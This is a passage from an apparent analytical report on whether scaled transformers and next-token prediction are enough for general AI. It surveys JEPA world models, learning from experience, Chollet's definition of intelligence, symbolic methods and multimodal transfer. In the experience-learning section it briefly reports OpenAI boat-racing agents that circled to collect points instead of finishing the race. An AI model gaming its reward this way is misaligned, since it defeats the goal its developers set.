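3. A second network, the predictor, receives these vectors along with markers for the positions of the missing blocks, and predicts a vector for each missing block.
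4. A slowly changing copy of the encoder processes the complete clip and supplies the correct vectors.
5. Training adjusts the encoder and the predictor to bring the predicted vectors closer to the correct ones.

The quantity to minimize is

Loss = ‖P(Δ, E(x)) − sg(Ē(y))‖₁

where x is the clip with blocks missing, y is the full clip, E is the encoder, Ē is its slow copy, P is the predictor and Δ marks the missing positions. The double bars with a subscript 1 mean adding up the absolute differences. If the predictor outputs (0.2, 0.9) for a missing block and the slow copy outputs (0.5, 0.7), the loss for that block is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5.

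Under this objective, the encoder helps create its own targets, so it could output (0, 0) for every block of every video. All predictions would then be perfect, but the network would have learned nothing, a failure researchers call collapse. Next-token prediction doesn't have this problem because the text fixes the true next token. To prevent collapse, researchers make the slow copy's weights a running average of the encoder's past weights and use the operation sg ("stop-gradient") to keep training from adjusting the targets to make them easier to predict.

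Meta's team trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video. They froze the encoder and trained a small classifier on its output to recognize actions and objects in six tests. Training on 11 times as many videos as a smaller baseline raised average accuracy by 1 point. Using a model with a billion weights instead of 300 million added another 1.5 points, and training for longer added 0.8. Longer clips at higher resolution raised the average to 88.2 percent, 4 points above the baseline.

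The encoder and the predictor are both transformers, and the blocks of video are tokens. So LeCun objects to what the network predicts and what data it learns from. His system supports the architecture claim, and it improved partly through increases in size and data, as language models have.

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, October 2026) extended the comparison to text. Earlier work had found that image models and language models represent things more similarly as they grow. Balestriero and LeCun prove that, under idealized conditions, JEPAs trained separately on images and on text learn the same representation up to a rotation, if each learns from pairs of observations of the same scene, such as two captions for one photograph. They also show that next-token prediction can be described as a JEPA that learns from worse pairs,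 because the beginning of a document and its continuation share the document's quirks as well as its subject.

A text JEPA with 109 million weights was trained on the texts of 940 million web images. The test measured how many of an item's ten nearest neighbors in the text model's representation were also among its ten nearest in an image model's. The average overlap was 18.4 percent, against 15.4 percent for Qwen2.5-72B, a language model 660 times larger. With 21.6 million training samples, a text JEPA matched the overlap that next-token prediction reached with 900 million samples of the same texts.

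These are large savings, but for a narrow goal. Even the better model disagreed with the image model on more than eight neighbors in ten. It also learned from text about images, which helps on this measure, while Qwen also learned to write code and answer questions. Balestriero and LeCun still used a language model to write image captions. Their result shows that next-token prediction is an inefficient way to align text with images, but it provides little evidence about whether a JEPA could match a language model at mathematics or law.

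### World models that take actions into account

A model that predicts video can learn what usually happens next. To choose an action, it also has to predict what would happen if it acted differently. LeCun's larger bet is on world models that do this by taking the action as an input. 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, about a talk he gave in September 2026, sums up his prediction that AI with only language and tokens will never cross the threshold of the physical world.

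Assran and colleagues built such a model on top of V-JEPA 2. They froze the encoder and trained a new transformer with 300 million weights on less than 62 hours of robot-arm video. The transformer predicts the next frame's representation from the earlier frames, the arm's position and the arm's action. The robot plans from a picture of the goal. A search program tries 800 candidate actions or action sequences in the model and compares the predicted outcomes with the goal's representation. It then tries new candidates close to the best ones, for ten rounds in all. The arm then makes the first move, the camera takes a new picture and the planning starts again.

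The team tested this on robot arms in two laboratories without any training data from either place. JEPA Wiki, a reference site on the method, lists these average success rates:

| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Reaching a position | 100% |
| Grasping a cup | 65% |
| Grasping a box | 25% |
| Moving a cup while holding it | 75% |
| Picking up and placing a cup | 80% |
| Picking up and placing a box | 65% |

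Each rate comes from only 20 trials, so differences of 10 or 15 points may be due to chance. Planning took about 16 seconds per action, compared with four minutes for a system that plans by generating video. Getting this far in unfamiliar rooms after 62 hours of robot data is impressive, but the tasks were short. People also supplied pictures of the goals and subgoals, so the model never had to work out which steps a job requires.

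Results from late 2026 are better. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) describes a JEPA that learns to predict states and generate actions in one training process, which prevents collapse by pushing the representations to spread out evenly in all directions. It succeeded on 89.7 percent of tasks involving a lot of physical contact, up from 28.6 percent for earlier JEPAs, and on 46.2 percent of long tasks, up from 10.9 percent, while planning 32 times faster. It still failed at more than half of the long tasks, where planning is supposed to help most.

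Other researchers have built on it. 智东西's *智澄AI联合清华、斯坦福发布世界模型，参数仅3910万* (2026) describes JEPA Dots, which also follows commands in everyday language, such as "pick up the red cup". The command helps determine which action the robot chooses, but JEPA Dots keeps it out of the part that predicts what an action will do, because picking up the red cup has the same result even if someone asked for the blue one. With 39 million weights, the model succeeded in 84.9 percent of attempts on the 40 tasks of a standard robot benchmark, slightly above the 82.8 percent of a model about six times larger. However, JEPA Dots had trained on all 40 tasks, so the result shows more about how small such a model can be than about whether it can handle new situations.

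LeCun is also working on learning after deployment. *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (NYU Center for Data Science, November 2026) described a world model that Ying Wang developed with LeCun and others. The model adjusts during planning when, for example, an object is lighter than expected.

Defenders of the recipe can answer that it already extends to this kind of data. The robot version of V-JEPA 2 is a transformer that predicts one step after another, much like a language model. Google has trained its Gemini models on several kinds of data from the start and is building robot models and interactive video models on them. Whether predicting representations counts as a new learning principle is partly a matter of definition. These JEPA results don't settle the factual question of whether a model that predicts raw data can learn as much about the effects of actions from as little robot data,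 because the comparisons are mostly with other JEPAs or with small models.

### Learning from experience

Silver and Sutton would replace human data with data from agents' own experience. Silver, once Sutton's doctoral student, led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind from 2013 to 2026. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that systems trained on human data are approaching their limits in mathematics, coding and science, because that data can't contain what people have yet to discover. They want agents that act over long periods instead of in short conversations, and that learn from measurable consequences instead of human ratings. A person who rates advice on the spot can reward only what already sounds sensible. A fitness assistant could instead get its reward from its user's heart rate, sleep and step count over many months.

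In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast from 2026, Sutton calls language models both a positive and a negative example of his bitter lesson. They made it possible to use enormous amounts of computation, but they depend on human knowledge, and the internet is finite. He and Javed, a former student of his, have founded Oak Lab to build agents that never stop learning.

Their main argument is that the world is vastly more complex than any mind, partly because it contains so many other minds. Any model of the world will be a rough approximation, so an agent has to keep adjusting to whatever part of the world it is in. Sutton says a language model can't do this because its weights never change once people are using it. More training data made by people or programs would not help. Javed's example is a drone that navigates by echoes, like a bat. Human experts would have to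 work out how such a drone should fly before they could create suitable training data, while a drone that learned from its own flights would not need the experts.

The interviewers pointed out that some self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation. Javed replied that large teams of engineers build those simulators and repair them whenever they fail to match real roads, and that an agent should learn and correct its own simulator. His reply is a fair description of the goal, but it doesn't show that the existing method fails. If the number of important tasks is manageable, companies may keep paying the engineers.

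Updating a model's weights during use is also difficult, because adjusting the whole network after each new example damages what the network has already learned, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Cursor, which makes programming software, avoids this with its autocomplete model by updating it on a large batch of data from many users. This is a limited form of continual learning, but it doesn't let a single user personalize the model.

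Sutton considers forgetting "totally curable". He would give every weight its own learning speed, and have the network learn those speeds, so that most weights hardly move when it learns something new. He would also keep adding units with random weights, since ordinary training starts with that variety and gradually loses it. These are still plans, and Oak Lab hopes to combine the methods over the next couple of years. Javed doesn't think they would work on an existing language model, which would have to be retrained from scratch.

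The approach's one famous success is AlphaZero, which Silver helped create in 2017. It learned chess without seeing a human game and beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. The tactics it learned are useless outside chess, but the same learning method also worked for other games. Silver founded Ineffable Intelligence to take the approach much further, without imitating human data at all. He had raised more than $1 billion for the company by April 2026, though the publication Transformer reports that it has no product and probably won't for a long time.

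Chess, however, offers unlimited free practice and a clear winner. Outside games, systems that learn from experience have needed a great deal of it. A reporter for the publication Transformer learned to drive in about 50 hours, while Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles, plus billions in simulation. Rewards are also hard to specify. In an early OpenAI experiment, agents steering boats in a racing game learned to circle and collect points instead of finishing the race. Adam Marblestone, a neuroscience-minded researcher formerly at DeepMind, thinks developers may have "dodged a bullet" by starting from human text, which gives models roughly human values before anyone trains them to pursue goals.

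Silver and Sutton's own example of the new era, DeepMind's theorem prover AlphaProof, learned from both human data and experience. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs made by people and generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker. This suggests that experience can go far beyond human data, but also that human data is a very good place to start. Javed doesn't object to pretraining as long as learning continues afterward, so on this point he is closer to Hassabis than to Silver.

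Sutton's further claim that AI has no examples of a system that learns a model of the world and then plans with it is too strong. DeepMind's MuZero learned to predict the course of games without being told the rules and used those predictions to plan, and V-JEPA 2 does something similar with robot arms. Javed immediately narrowed the claim to models built from abstractions the agent has discovered itself, such as the private vocabulary an athlete develops for parts of a movement. That version is harder to refute, and LeWAM's trouble with long tasks suggests that planning at several levels of detail remains difficult.

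### Chollet's definition of intelligence

The competitive programmers in Sutskever's example were nearly equal in skill but had needed very different amounts of practice. François Chollet, a former Google engineer, had already made that difference the basis of a definition. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it knew beforehand, how much experience it had and how hard the tasks were to generalize to. In simplified form, for learners that reach the same level of skill,

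intelligence = average over tasks of: generalization difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

Suppose two programs reach the same level at an unfamiliar board game, one after ten games and the other after a million. If both started with the same knowledge, the first is far more intelligent by this definition, although an opponent couldn't tell them apart. A third program that needed no practice because an engineer had written the strategy into it would also score low, since the strategy counts as prior knowledge. Chollet argues that developers can produce skill by supplying enough knowledge or data, so we can't tell from skill alone how a system will cope with something new.

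By this standard, a model that needed trillions of tokens starts with an enormous denominator. Chollet expects such a model to struggle when a task differs enough from its training that stored patterns no longer help, and he designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to test this. But it doesn't follow from his definition that matching people at every job requires a high score. Someone who needs a contract checked cares about the result, and may not mind that the system read every contract on the internet first. In-context learning is a further complication, because a model that needed a huge amount of training data may then learn a new task from three examples. The definition matters most where tasks keep changing and nobody can prepare for them.

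### Adding symbolic methods

Chollet proposes combining neural networks with a search through small programs, and in 2025 he co-founded a company, Ndea, to develop this approach. Others have also proposed adding symbolic methods, which apply explicit rules to symbols. Their appeal is clear in arithmetic, where the rule for carrying a digit works as well for fifty-digit numbers as for two-digit ones. GPT-3, by contrast, handled two-digit numbers almost perfectly but mostly failed with five-digit ones.

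The psychologist Gary Marcus has argued for such combinations for decades. *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025) sets out his case against scaling alone. He compares scaling laws to Moore's law, a trend in computer chips that held for decades and then arguably slowed, and argues that a model can keep getting better at predicting words without understanding them. He notes that xAI's Grok 3 used 15 times as much computation as its predecessor and still made basic errors in mathematics and spelling. He thinks more time to reason would help models in mathematics and coding, because developers can generate verified training data there, but would probably not be enough for the open-ended real world.

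Marcus's forecast of only "mild improvements" has held up poorly, since models went from making spelling mistakes to proving new theorems in less than two years. His narrower points have held up better. Progress has depended heavily on reinforcement learning and carefully chosen data, and it has been fastest where programs can check the answers. Symbolic methods have a much smaller role in this progress than Marcus had in mind. A supporter could point out that a proof checker is a symbolic program, but it only verifies the proof, which a neural network has to find.

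Yuan Cao, formerly of DeepMind, predicts that language models will never invent truly new things. He compares a model to a net whose mesh gets finer with more data and weights but always has holes. He thinks people arrived at ideas such as number and entropy by continually revising a graph of concepts in their minds. A trained model's weights are fixed, so he argues that it can only recombine what it has stored. Cao's company, Unreasonable Labs, raised $13.5 million in March 2026 to combine language models with symbolic procedures.

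In an early demonstration, an engineer asked the company's system for a 3D-printed sheet that would be strong, flexible and light, and it proposed a layered lattice like the scales of a butterfly's wing. Journalists at the publication Transformer gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary language model, and got a similar design that looked passable to them. Scientists have published work on such lattices for decades, so neither design required a new idea.

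The argument from fixed weights is also incomplete, because a model can write a new definition in its chain of thought and use it in later steps, so its weights need not contain every concept it works with. New proofs are evidence that recombination can go further than Cao suggests. He could answer that a proof may use only familiar concepts, and that inventing a concept like entropy is a different achievement, much as Hassabis separates inventing Go from playing it well. Testing that distinction would require defining in advance what counts as a new concept.

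### Where the views part

Scaled-up language models might find the missing ingredient themselves. Marblestone points out that a model unable to learn continually could still be good enough at research to invent a method for doing so, though he doubts this will happen soon. The sufficiency claim would then be false as stated, since the method would be a new learning principle, but companies would have lost little by betting on scaling.

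Leaving definitions aside, the critics and the defenders of the recipe expect different answers to these questions:

- **Kinds of data.** Does predicting raw tokens teach a model as much about images, video and physical action as predicting representations does, with the same amount of data? LeCun expects not.
- **Computation and memory.** Can a transformer with a long enough context window find and use what it needs, or does it need another kind of memory? Hassabis is unsure, while Sutton thinks the weights themselves have to keep changing.
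- **Pretraining.** Does more of it still add useful abilities, or mainly lower the loss? Sutskever and Marcus both expect diminishing returns.
- **Later training.** Do skills learned on tasks with checkable answers carry over to work without them? Sutskever's two students suggest that little will carry over.
- **New problems.** Can models solve problems unlike any in their training, and stay reliable over long tasks? Chollet and Cao doubt the first, and LeCun argues that errors compound as a model generates more tokens, which would rule out the second.
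- **Learning efficiency.** How much more experience than a person does a model need to learn something new, and can it keep what it learns after deployment? All the critics except Marcus and Cao put this near the center of their case.

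## Whether one architecture fits every kind of data

The layers of a transformer process vectors in the same way whether they came from a novel, a photograph or a robot arm. A transformer can therefore accept any data that a program can write as a sequence, which makes the weakest form of the architecture claim almost trivially true. It is harder to say how well a transformer learns from each kind of data, and whether learning from one kind helps with another.

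### Turning images, sound and actions into tokens

Most image models follow the method of the Vision Transformer, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. A program cuts the image into square patches and lists them row by row. If the image is H pixels high and W pixels wide, and each patch is P pixels on a side, the number of tokens is

N = HW / P²

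An image of 224 by 224 pixels, divided into patches of 16 by 16, gives a 14 by 14 grid of 196 tokens. Each patch contains 256 pixels with three color values each, so it starts as a list of 768 numbers. A learned matrix converts this list into the token's vector, and the model adds a position vector, as it does for words.

Smaller patches preserve more detail but require more computation. Halving each patch's side to 8 pixels gives 784 tokens and 16 times as many pairs of tokens for attention to compare. If every pixel were a token, there would be about 2.5 billion pairs.

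Video is a series of such images, so an hour of video at one frame per second comes to 705,600 tokens. For sound, a program usually cuts the recording into short slices and measures how strong each frequency is in each slice. With a new slice every 20 milliseconds, half a minute of speech becomes 1,500 tokens.

Robot movements are already numbers, but they vary continuously, while a model's vocabulary is a finite list. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) describe Gato, a DeepMind model that could control a robot arm. They gave pieces of text the numbers 0 to 31,999 and used the next 1,024 for quantities such as the torque on a joint. They scaled each quantity to lie between −1 and 1 and divided that range into 1,024 equal bins. A scaled torque of 0.3 falls in bin 665, counting from zero, so it becomes token 32,665. Gato predicts such tokens one at a time, and a program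 converts them back into torques.

Images are harder to predict this way, because a patch can be almost any list of 768 numbers, too many for a model to give each one a probability. Some developers let the model read images but predict only text. Others train a separate network to replace each patch with the closest entry in a fixed codebook. A third method is diffusion, in which the model learns to turn random noise into an image in small steps. The same transformer architecture works with all three methods, but only the codebook lets it predict images as it predicts words. Evidence that the transformer works for images is therefore not always evidence that next-token prediction works for them.

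### Learning to see without built-in assumptions

Until 2020 the best image-recognition systems were convolutional networks, which are designed to group neighboring pixels and to treat a pattern the same way wherever it appears in the picture. The Vision Transformer has very little of this built in, so it even has to learn from data which patches are next to each other.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained a transformer to name what labeled photographs show. When trained on the 1.3 million images of ImageNet, a standard collection, it scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size. When trained on 303 million images, it scored higher than they did. The largest version reached 88.55 percent accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 87.54 percent for a large convolutional network trained on the same 303 million images, and took about a quarter of the processor time to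 train. They concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias", where "inductive bias" means built-in assumptions.

Convolutional networks soon caught up with transformers. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) describes a redesigned convolutional network that matched or beat transformers of similar size after pretraining on a large dataset. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) trained another family of convolutional networks on a very large labeled dataset, using up to 110,000 processor-core hours. People had thought this kind of training favored transformers. With comparable computation, these networks matched the reported results of Vision Transformers, and the best reached 90.4 percent accuracy on ImageNet.

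A transformer can learn to recognize images with almost no built-in knowledge of them, but it doesn't outperform a good convolutional network. Its practical advantage is that the same layers can also process text. These models learned from human labels, so their success supports the claim about architecture but doesn't show that an image model can learn by predicting patches.

### Reusing a language model for other data

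In *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines* (2021), Lu, Abbeel and colleagues tested whether the computations a transformer learns from text are useful for data unrelated to text. They froze GPT-2's attention and feed-forward layers. For each new task, they trained only the input and output layers, the position vectors and some scaling factors. In one image task, these made up 0.086 percent of the weights. Tokens could therefore exchange information only through connections that GPT-2 had learned from text.

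The seven tasks included recalling strings of bits, evaluating nested expressions, recognizing photographs and classifying proteins by their fold. On the expressions, the frozen GPT-2 was right 38.4 percent of the time, about the same as a transformer trained entirely on that task. On the proteins, it was right 12.7 percent of the time, while the transformer trained entirely on that task was right 9 percent of the time. Lu and colleagues suggested that language models learn something close to general-purpose computation.

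Four months later, Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, found a flaw. Lu and colleagues had used the same learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, for nearly every task. That rate was just below the point where full training breaks down. Rothermel and colleagues repeated four of the tasks with many learning rates and got these accuracies at the best one:

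| Starting weights | What they trained | Nested expressions | Digits | Photos in patches | Photos pixel by pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Small outer parts | 38.9% | 98.0% | 61.8% | 44.2% |
| From text | Small outer parts | 46.1% | 98.5% | 66.3% | 54.7% |
| Random | Everything | 57.6% | 98.7% | 77.8% | 62.0% |
| From text | Everything | 56.3% | 99.0% | 77.7% | 67.8% |

Training the whole model beat freezing on all four tasks, so the most striking result of 2021 was due to a poor setting. Pretraining on text still helped every frozen model. It also helped a fully trained model when photographs were given as 1,024 separate pixels, but not on the expressions or the ordinary photographs. Perhaps GPT-2 had learned ways of relating distant positions in a long sequence, which matter less when a photograph is split into 64 patches.

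### One network for 604 tasks

Gato was a single network trained on many kinds of data. Reed and colleagues gave it 1.2 billion weights so that it could control a real robot arm without delay. They trained it on 604 tasks, including playing video games, controlling simulated robots, stacking blocks, captioning images and chatting. For the simulated tasks, it learned to imitate specialist programs that had been trained by reinforcement learning. Gato scored at least 50 percent on more than 450 tasks, on a scale where 0 percent is random behavior and 100 percent is the specialist's score.

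This breadth made Gato worse at Atari games. It matched or beat the average person at 23 of them, while a model of the same design and size trained only on Atari did so at 44. Larger versions of Gato consistently did better than smaller ones, so a lack of capacity may explain some of the difference.

Reed and colleagues also held back four tasks, pretrained smaller versions of Gato on different mixtures of data, and fine-tuned each version on a limited number of demonstrations. Pretraining on text and images alone did not help with swinging up a pole on a cart, and it made a simulated assembly task harder to learn. It did help with collecting apples in a three-dimensional world, perhaps because the scenes look somewhat like photographs. In Atari boxing, a network that started from random weights did better than all the pretrained ones.

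In 2022, one set of weights could hold hundreds of skills, but knowledge transferred mainly between similar tasks. Gato's robot data had always shown a red block being stacked on a blue one. After training on 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, Gato succeeded 60 percent of the time, while a model trained only on those demonstrations succeeded 0.5 percent of the time.

Later robot models kept action tokens and relied more on pretraining. *RoboCat* (2023) describes an agent that controlled several kinds of robot arm and took its instructions as a picture of the finished task. It used a pretrained image codebook. According to *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), developers of such models typically start with a network that already handles images and text, then fine-tune it to imitate recorded actions. Text and images made up less than 15 percent of Gato's training data,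 so its successors are a better test of whether knowledge from the internet helps a robot.

### Sharing a design and sharing knowledge

Two hospitals could train the same transformer architecture, one on patients' records and the other on X-rays, and the resulting models might share nothing but code. A single network could also learn from both but store what it learned from each in largely separate weights. Knowledge is shared only if training on the records makes the model better at X-rays than it would otherwise be. The claim that one architecture fits every kind of data requires only that the architecture can learn each kind separately, but the hope that more kinds of data will make a model generally more capable depends on shared knowledge.

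Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, trained 457 models to compare how learning from images and text improves with scale. In most of them, image patches and text entered the same transformer from the start. The average loss followed

L ∝ C^−0.049

where C is the training computation. Ten times as much computation reduced the loss by about 11 percent, and GPT-3's exponent for text alone was nearly the same, at −0.048. Models with a separate image network in front of the transformer improved at the same rate but needed more weights, so a specialized component gave no lasting advantage.

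These models predicted only text, sometimes with an image to help. Predicting images as well changes the result. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), including LeCun, trained one transformer to predict text tokens and to generate images by diffusion. They found that the best use of ten times more computation is to train on about 3.4 times more text and 4.3 times more image data. Compared with a model with a billion weights, the ratio of image data to text needed is 14 times as high at 100 billion weights and 51 times as high at a trillion. Past a certain size, developers would have to train too little on images or too much on text. A mixture of experts halves the difference between the text and image exponents for model size, but does not remove it.

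Both kinds of data can still share a model with little loss in performance. With the same amount of computation, Tong and colleagues' standard model had a perplexity of 13.3 on web text, compared with 13.6 for one trained only on text. Their results improved when text and image tokens shared attention but had separate feed-forward networks. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), from researchers at Meta and Oxford, recommends the same division. With a mixture of experts, most experts came to specialize in text, and largely the same experts were used for describing images as for generating them. "One architecture" increasingly means that all tokens exchange information through shared attention, while separate parts of the model process each kind.

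**Text helps vision, though the reason is unclear.** The Meta and Oxford researchers kept image data fixed at 50 billion tokens and added up to 200 billion tokens of text. Scores on questions about images rose steadily, most of all for questions that needed knowledge or involved reading text and charts. Images generated without any prompt also improved. Real text probably supplies knowledge that helps with questions about science diagrams, but some of its benefit for generating images must have a simpler cause than knowledge of the world. When the researchers replaced web text with a meaningless language in which every word was one letter repeated several times, the image-generation loss fell more than it did with real text, and that gain can't come from facts about the world.

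**Images help language much less.** Adding image-understanding data slightly worsened the models' performance on text, which the researchers attribute mostly to captions being unlike ordinary writing. Tong and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after finding that video without captions did no harm. In *More Than Seeing*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) designed a cleaner test. They trained pairs of models on the same text in the same order, but replaced every image with blank padding for one model in each pair. This removed the visual content but kept the captions.

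Across six sizes, the loss on ordinary text differed by an average of only 0.006 percent. On text that accompanied images, the model without images had a loss 3 to 4 percent higher at the smallest budgets and 8 percent higher at the largest, so images became more useful with scale. Wu and colleagues then tested whether having seen images helped the models solve spatial problems posed only in words. It helped most consistently with locating things, navigating and planning moves, and less consistently with geometry and physical common sense.

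Transfer can also fail between two tasks that involve the same pictures. The Meta and Oxford researchers used computer-generated scenes of simple objects and removed one concept at a time from either the recognition data or the drawing data. A model that had learned to recognize yellow objects but had never drawn one could not draw one on request. Learning to recognize relations, sizes and counts did help with drawing them. A model that had only drawn a color could not answer questions about it, but learned to do so much faster than a model that had never encountered the color. The model evidently has some knowledge before it can use it in a new task, so a test without further training can underestimate transfer.

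**General data helps a model predict the effects of actions.** Tong and colleagues wrote a robot's movements as ordinary numbers in text and trained their model to predict what the robot's camera would show next. Training on 50 billion tokens of navigation data and 50 billion of general video gave better plans than training on 100 billion tokens of navigation data alone. When they varied the mixture, results were competitive with only about 1 percent navigation data. This supports LeCun's view that video teaches a model how the physical world behaves. It fits less well with his objection to the recipe, because the same model also predicted text and needed no special design for actions. However, they scored the plans against recorded routes through familiar kinds of places, which is an easier test than sending a robot somewhere new.

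### Languages that nobody could learn

If a transformer has few built-in assumptions, it should also be able to learn languages that people can't. Linguists call a language impossible if its rules break constraints that all human languages seem to obey, for example by placing a verb's ending exactly four words after the verb. Noam Chomsky and others have argued that language models can't tell such languages from real ones. Earlier experiments suggested that they can, because small GPT-2 models learned impossible languages less well than English.

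Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, repeated the test with larger models. They altered a collection of about 10 million words of English according to various rules, trained the models on each version, and measured how much higher the perplexity was than on a matching version without the alteration:

| Rule | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2, 3B | Qwen2.5, 0.5B | Qwen2.5, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
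| Reverse everything after a marker | 9.9% | 6.9% | 5.5% | 2.9% |
| Put verb markers four words late | 32.9% | 13.2% | 2.2% | 1.2% |
| List even-numbered tokens first, then odd | 30.3% | 15.0% | 13.3% | 10.1% |
| Use a fixed shuffle for each sentence length | 58.3% | 36.6% | 21.8% | 17.0% |
| Shuffle at random | 83.9% | 91.8% | 33.6% | 39.3% |

The largest model almost closed the gap for the first two rules. Random shuffling stayed hard, as it should for any learner, because it follows no rule and destroys the original order.

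Size explains less of this than the paper's title suggests. GPT-2 differs from the newer models in much more than size. Within the Qwen family, the gap for the fixed shuffle was the same at 7 billion weights as at half a billion, and fell only at 14 billion. Jia and colleagues also took Llama and Qwen models already pretrained on trillions of tokens of ordinary text and fine-tuned them on the altered English, so the experiment mostly shows how well a model trained on English adapts to a scrambled version. It does not show that a large transformer would learn an impossible language from scratch as easily as a real one.

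Jia and colleagues attribute the results to the meaning each rule preserves, arguing that larger models rely more on meaning and less on grammar. The distance between related words may be a simpler explanation. Reversing a whole text keeps neighboring words together, and it did not worsen the Llama models' performance. The shuffles scatter words that belong together, and the fixed shuffle also requires a model to learn a different arrangement for every sentence length. The usual ways of encoding position give transformers a mild built-in preference for relating nearby tokens.

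This flexibility supports the architecture claim, because a network that can adapt to backward English is more likely to work on proteins or sensor readings than one built around human grammar. But flexible learners usually need more data, because they have to rule out many possibilities that a child may never consider.

### Where the fit is weakest

Current models are noticeably worse at interpreting images than text. In *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026), a Google test with questions that are easy for people, errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers. One cause may be the order of training. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* describes a "vision laziness" in models that receive images only late in pretraining. These models have already learned to guess from language, so training does less to improve their visual parts. For example, such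 a model could often answer a question about the color of a banana correctly without using the picture. Including images from the start of pretraining reduces the problem and does not require a change in architecture.

How images are represented also affects the results. Tong and colleagues got their best results with a separate network, already trained on images and captions, that converted each picture into vectors. A version that used raw pixels did about as well on text and came fairly close on questions about images, but it generated worse pictures. Their best system therefore still depended on a specialized component, though Shukor and colleagues' results suggest that such a component may not always be necessary.

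Interactive video is further behind. Google's Genie 3 generates a scene from a text prompt and updates it as a user or an AI agent moves through it. The publication Transformer reported in July 2026 that these scenes last only a few minutes and allow little beyond actions such as walking and jumping. World Labs, which builds similar systems, said that both Genie 3 and its own model produce "what a viewer would see, not what is", so a city can look perfect from above but become incoherent when someone drives through it.

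It isn't clear whether the architecture or the data limits today's world models. Oliver Cameron, who runs a company that makes them, compares current systems to GPT-2, which suggests that they mainly need more scale. But the most useful data would be first-person video of ordinary tasks, and far less of that exists than text. Developers therefore have to commission much of what they need, and some companies now pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry with head-mounted cameras.

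Robots face the same shortage, and their mistakes can do more harm. The tests also tend to be narrow. RoboCat's tasks all took place on a tabletop, and an observer could judge success from the final arrangement of objects. Pouring without spilling, or handing someone a knife safely, can't be judged that way. V-JEPA 2 handled only short tasks. A transformer may still be able to control a robot well, but the evidence for the architecture claim is much stronger for data that the internet already contains in huge amounts.

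### How much the transformer itself matters

Millidge suspects that the transformer is one member of a wider class of suitable networks, and the evidence from vision fits this well. Convolutional networks matched transformers in vision with comparable computation, although they have very different assumptions built in. Two designs can therefore be equally good for one kind of data even if only one is convenient for all kinds.

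The class has limits, though. Lu and colleagues also tested an LSTM, the standard recurrent network before transformers. Trained fully on each task, it did as well as a transformer on digits and on photographs split into patches, where the sequences had 64 tokens. It did much worse on nested expressions, with 512 tokens, where it scored 17.1 percent to the transformer's 38 percent, and on photographs given pixel by pixel, with 1,024 tokens, where it scored 11.7 percent to the transformer's 42 percent. An LSTM has to carry information across these longer sequences in a running state.

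Lu and colleagues then compared networks with random, frozen weights, which removes any effect of pretraining. On photographs split into patches, the transformer reached 61.7 percent accuracy and a three-layer LSTM reached 34.4 percent. A 12-layer LSTM did barely better than guessing until they added each layer's input to its output, as transformers do. Some of the transformer's success therefore comes from a technique that other architectures can also use.

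The hybrids in Kimi K3, Solar Open 2 and the Alice model rely mostly on a fixed-size memory and are the most important test for language. Their success is good evidence that a model doesn't need ordinary attention in every layer. It doesn't prove that hybrids learn more from the same computation, because Moonshot also made Kimi K3 nearly three times as large as its predecessor. Developers adopted hybrids largely to reduce the computing resources needed for long inputs, and all three models keep some ordinary attention, which suggests their developers did not trust the fixed-size memory to do everything.

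Diffusion language models depart from the recipe in another way, by starting with a masked or noisy passage and filling in many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. Most still use a transformer, so their success or failure is better evidence about next-token prediction than about the architecture. Tong and colleagues trained one transformer with next-token prediction for text and diffusion for images, showing that a single model can learn from both at the same time.

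OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to study new architectures, according to the publication Transformer. If that work succeeds, leading models could stop using the 2017 design. The looser architecture claim could still hold, because the replacement would probably still have to accept any sequence of tokens and train efficiently on very many of them.

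## What a transformer can compute, and what longer contexts add

An architecture that accepts any sequence of tokens may still be unable to compute the right answer from it. A transformer goes through a fixed number of layers to produce each token, however hard the question is. Theorists have proved that this limits which problems it can solve when it answers immediately, and that writing out enough intermediate steps removes much of the limit. Those steps take up space in the context window, which is one reason developers have made windows longer.

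### Layers and sequential work

Within a layer, a graphics chip can process all the tokens of an input at once, but the layers have to run in order because each one needs the output of the one before. A model with 80 layers therefore does 80 rounds of computation before it produces a token. A longer input increases the computation in each round but not the number of rounds, which becomes a problem when every step of a task depends on the result of the previous step.

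Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row, and someone swaps them two at a time:

| Positions swapped | Order of the cups afterward |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| 3 and 5 | C B E D A |
| 2 and 4 | C D E B A |
| 1 and 2 | D C E B A |

Anyone watching only has to remember the current order, one of 120 possible orders, and update it after each swap. A recurrent network can do the same because it carries a running state from token to token. A transformer using this method would handle one swap per layer and soon run out of layers.

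It can do better by combining pairs of consecutive swaps. Swapping positions 1 and 3 and then 3 and 5 has the same effect as one rearrangement that moves the cup in position 1 to position 5, the cup in 5 to 3, and the cup in 3 to 1. Pairs of rearrangements combine in the same way, so eight swaps take three rounds of combining and a million take 20. But the number of rounds grows with the number of swaps, while the number of layers stays the same.

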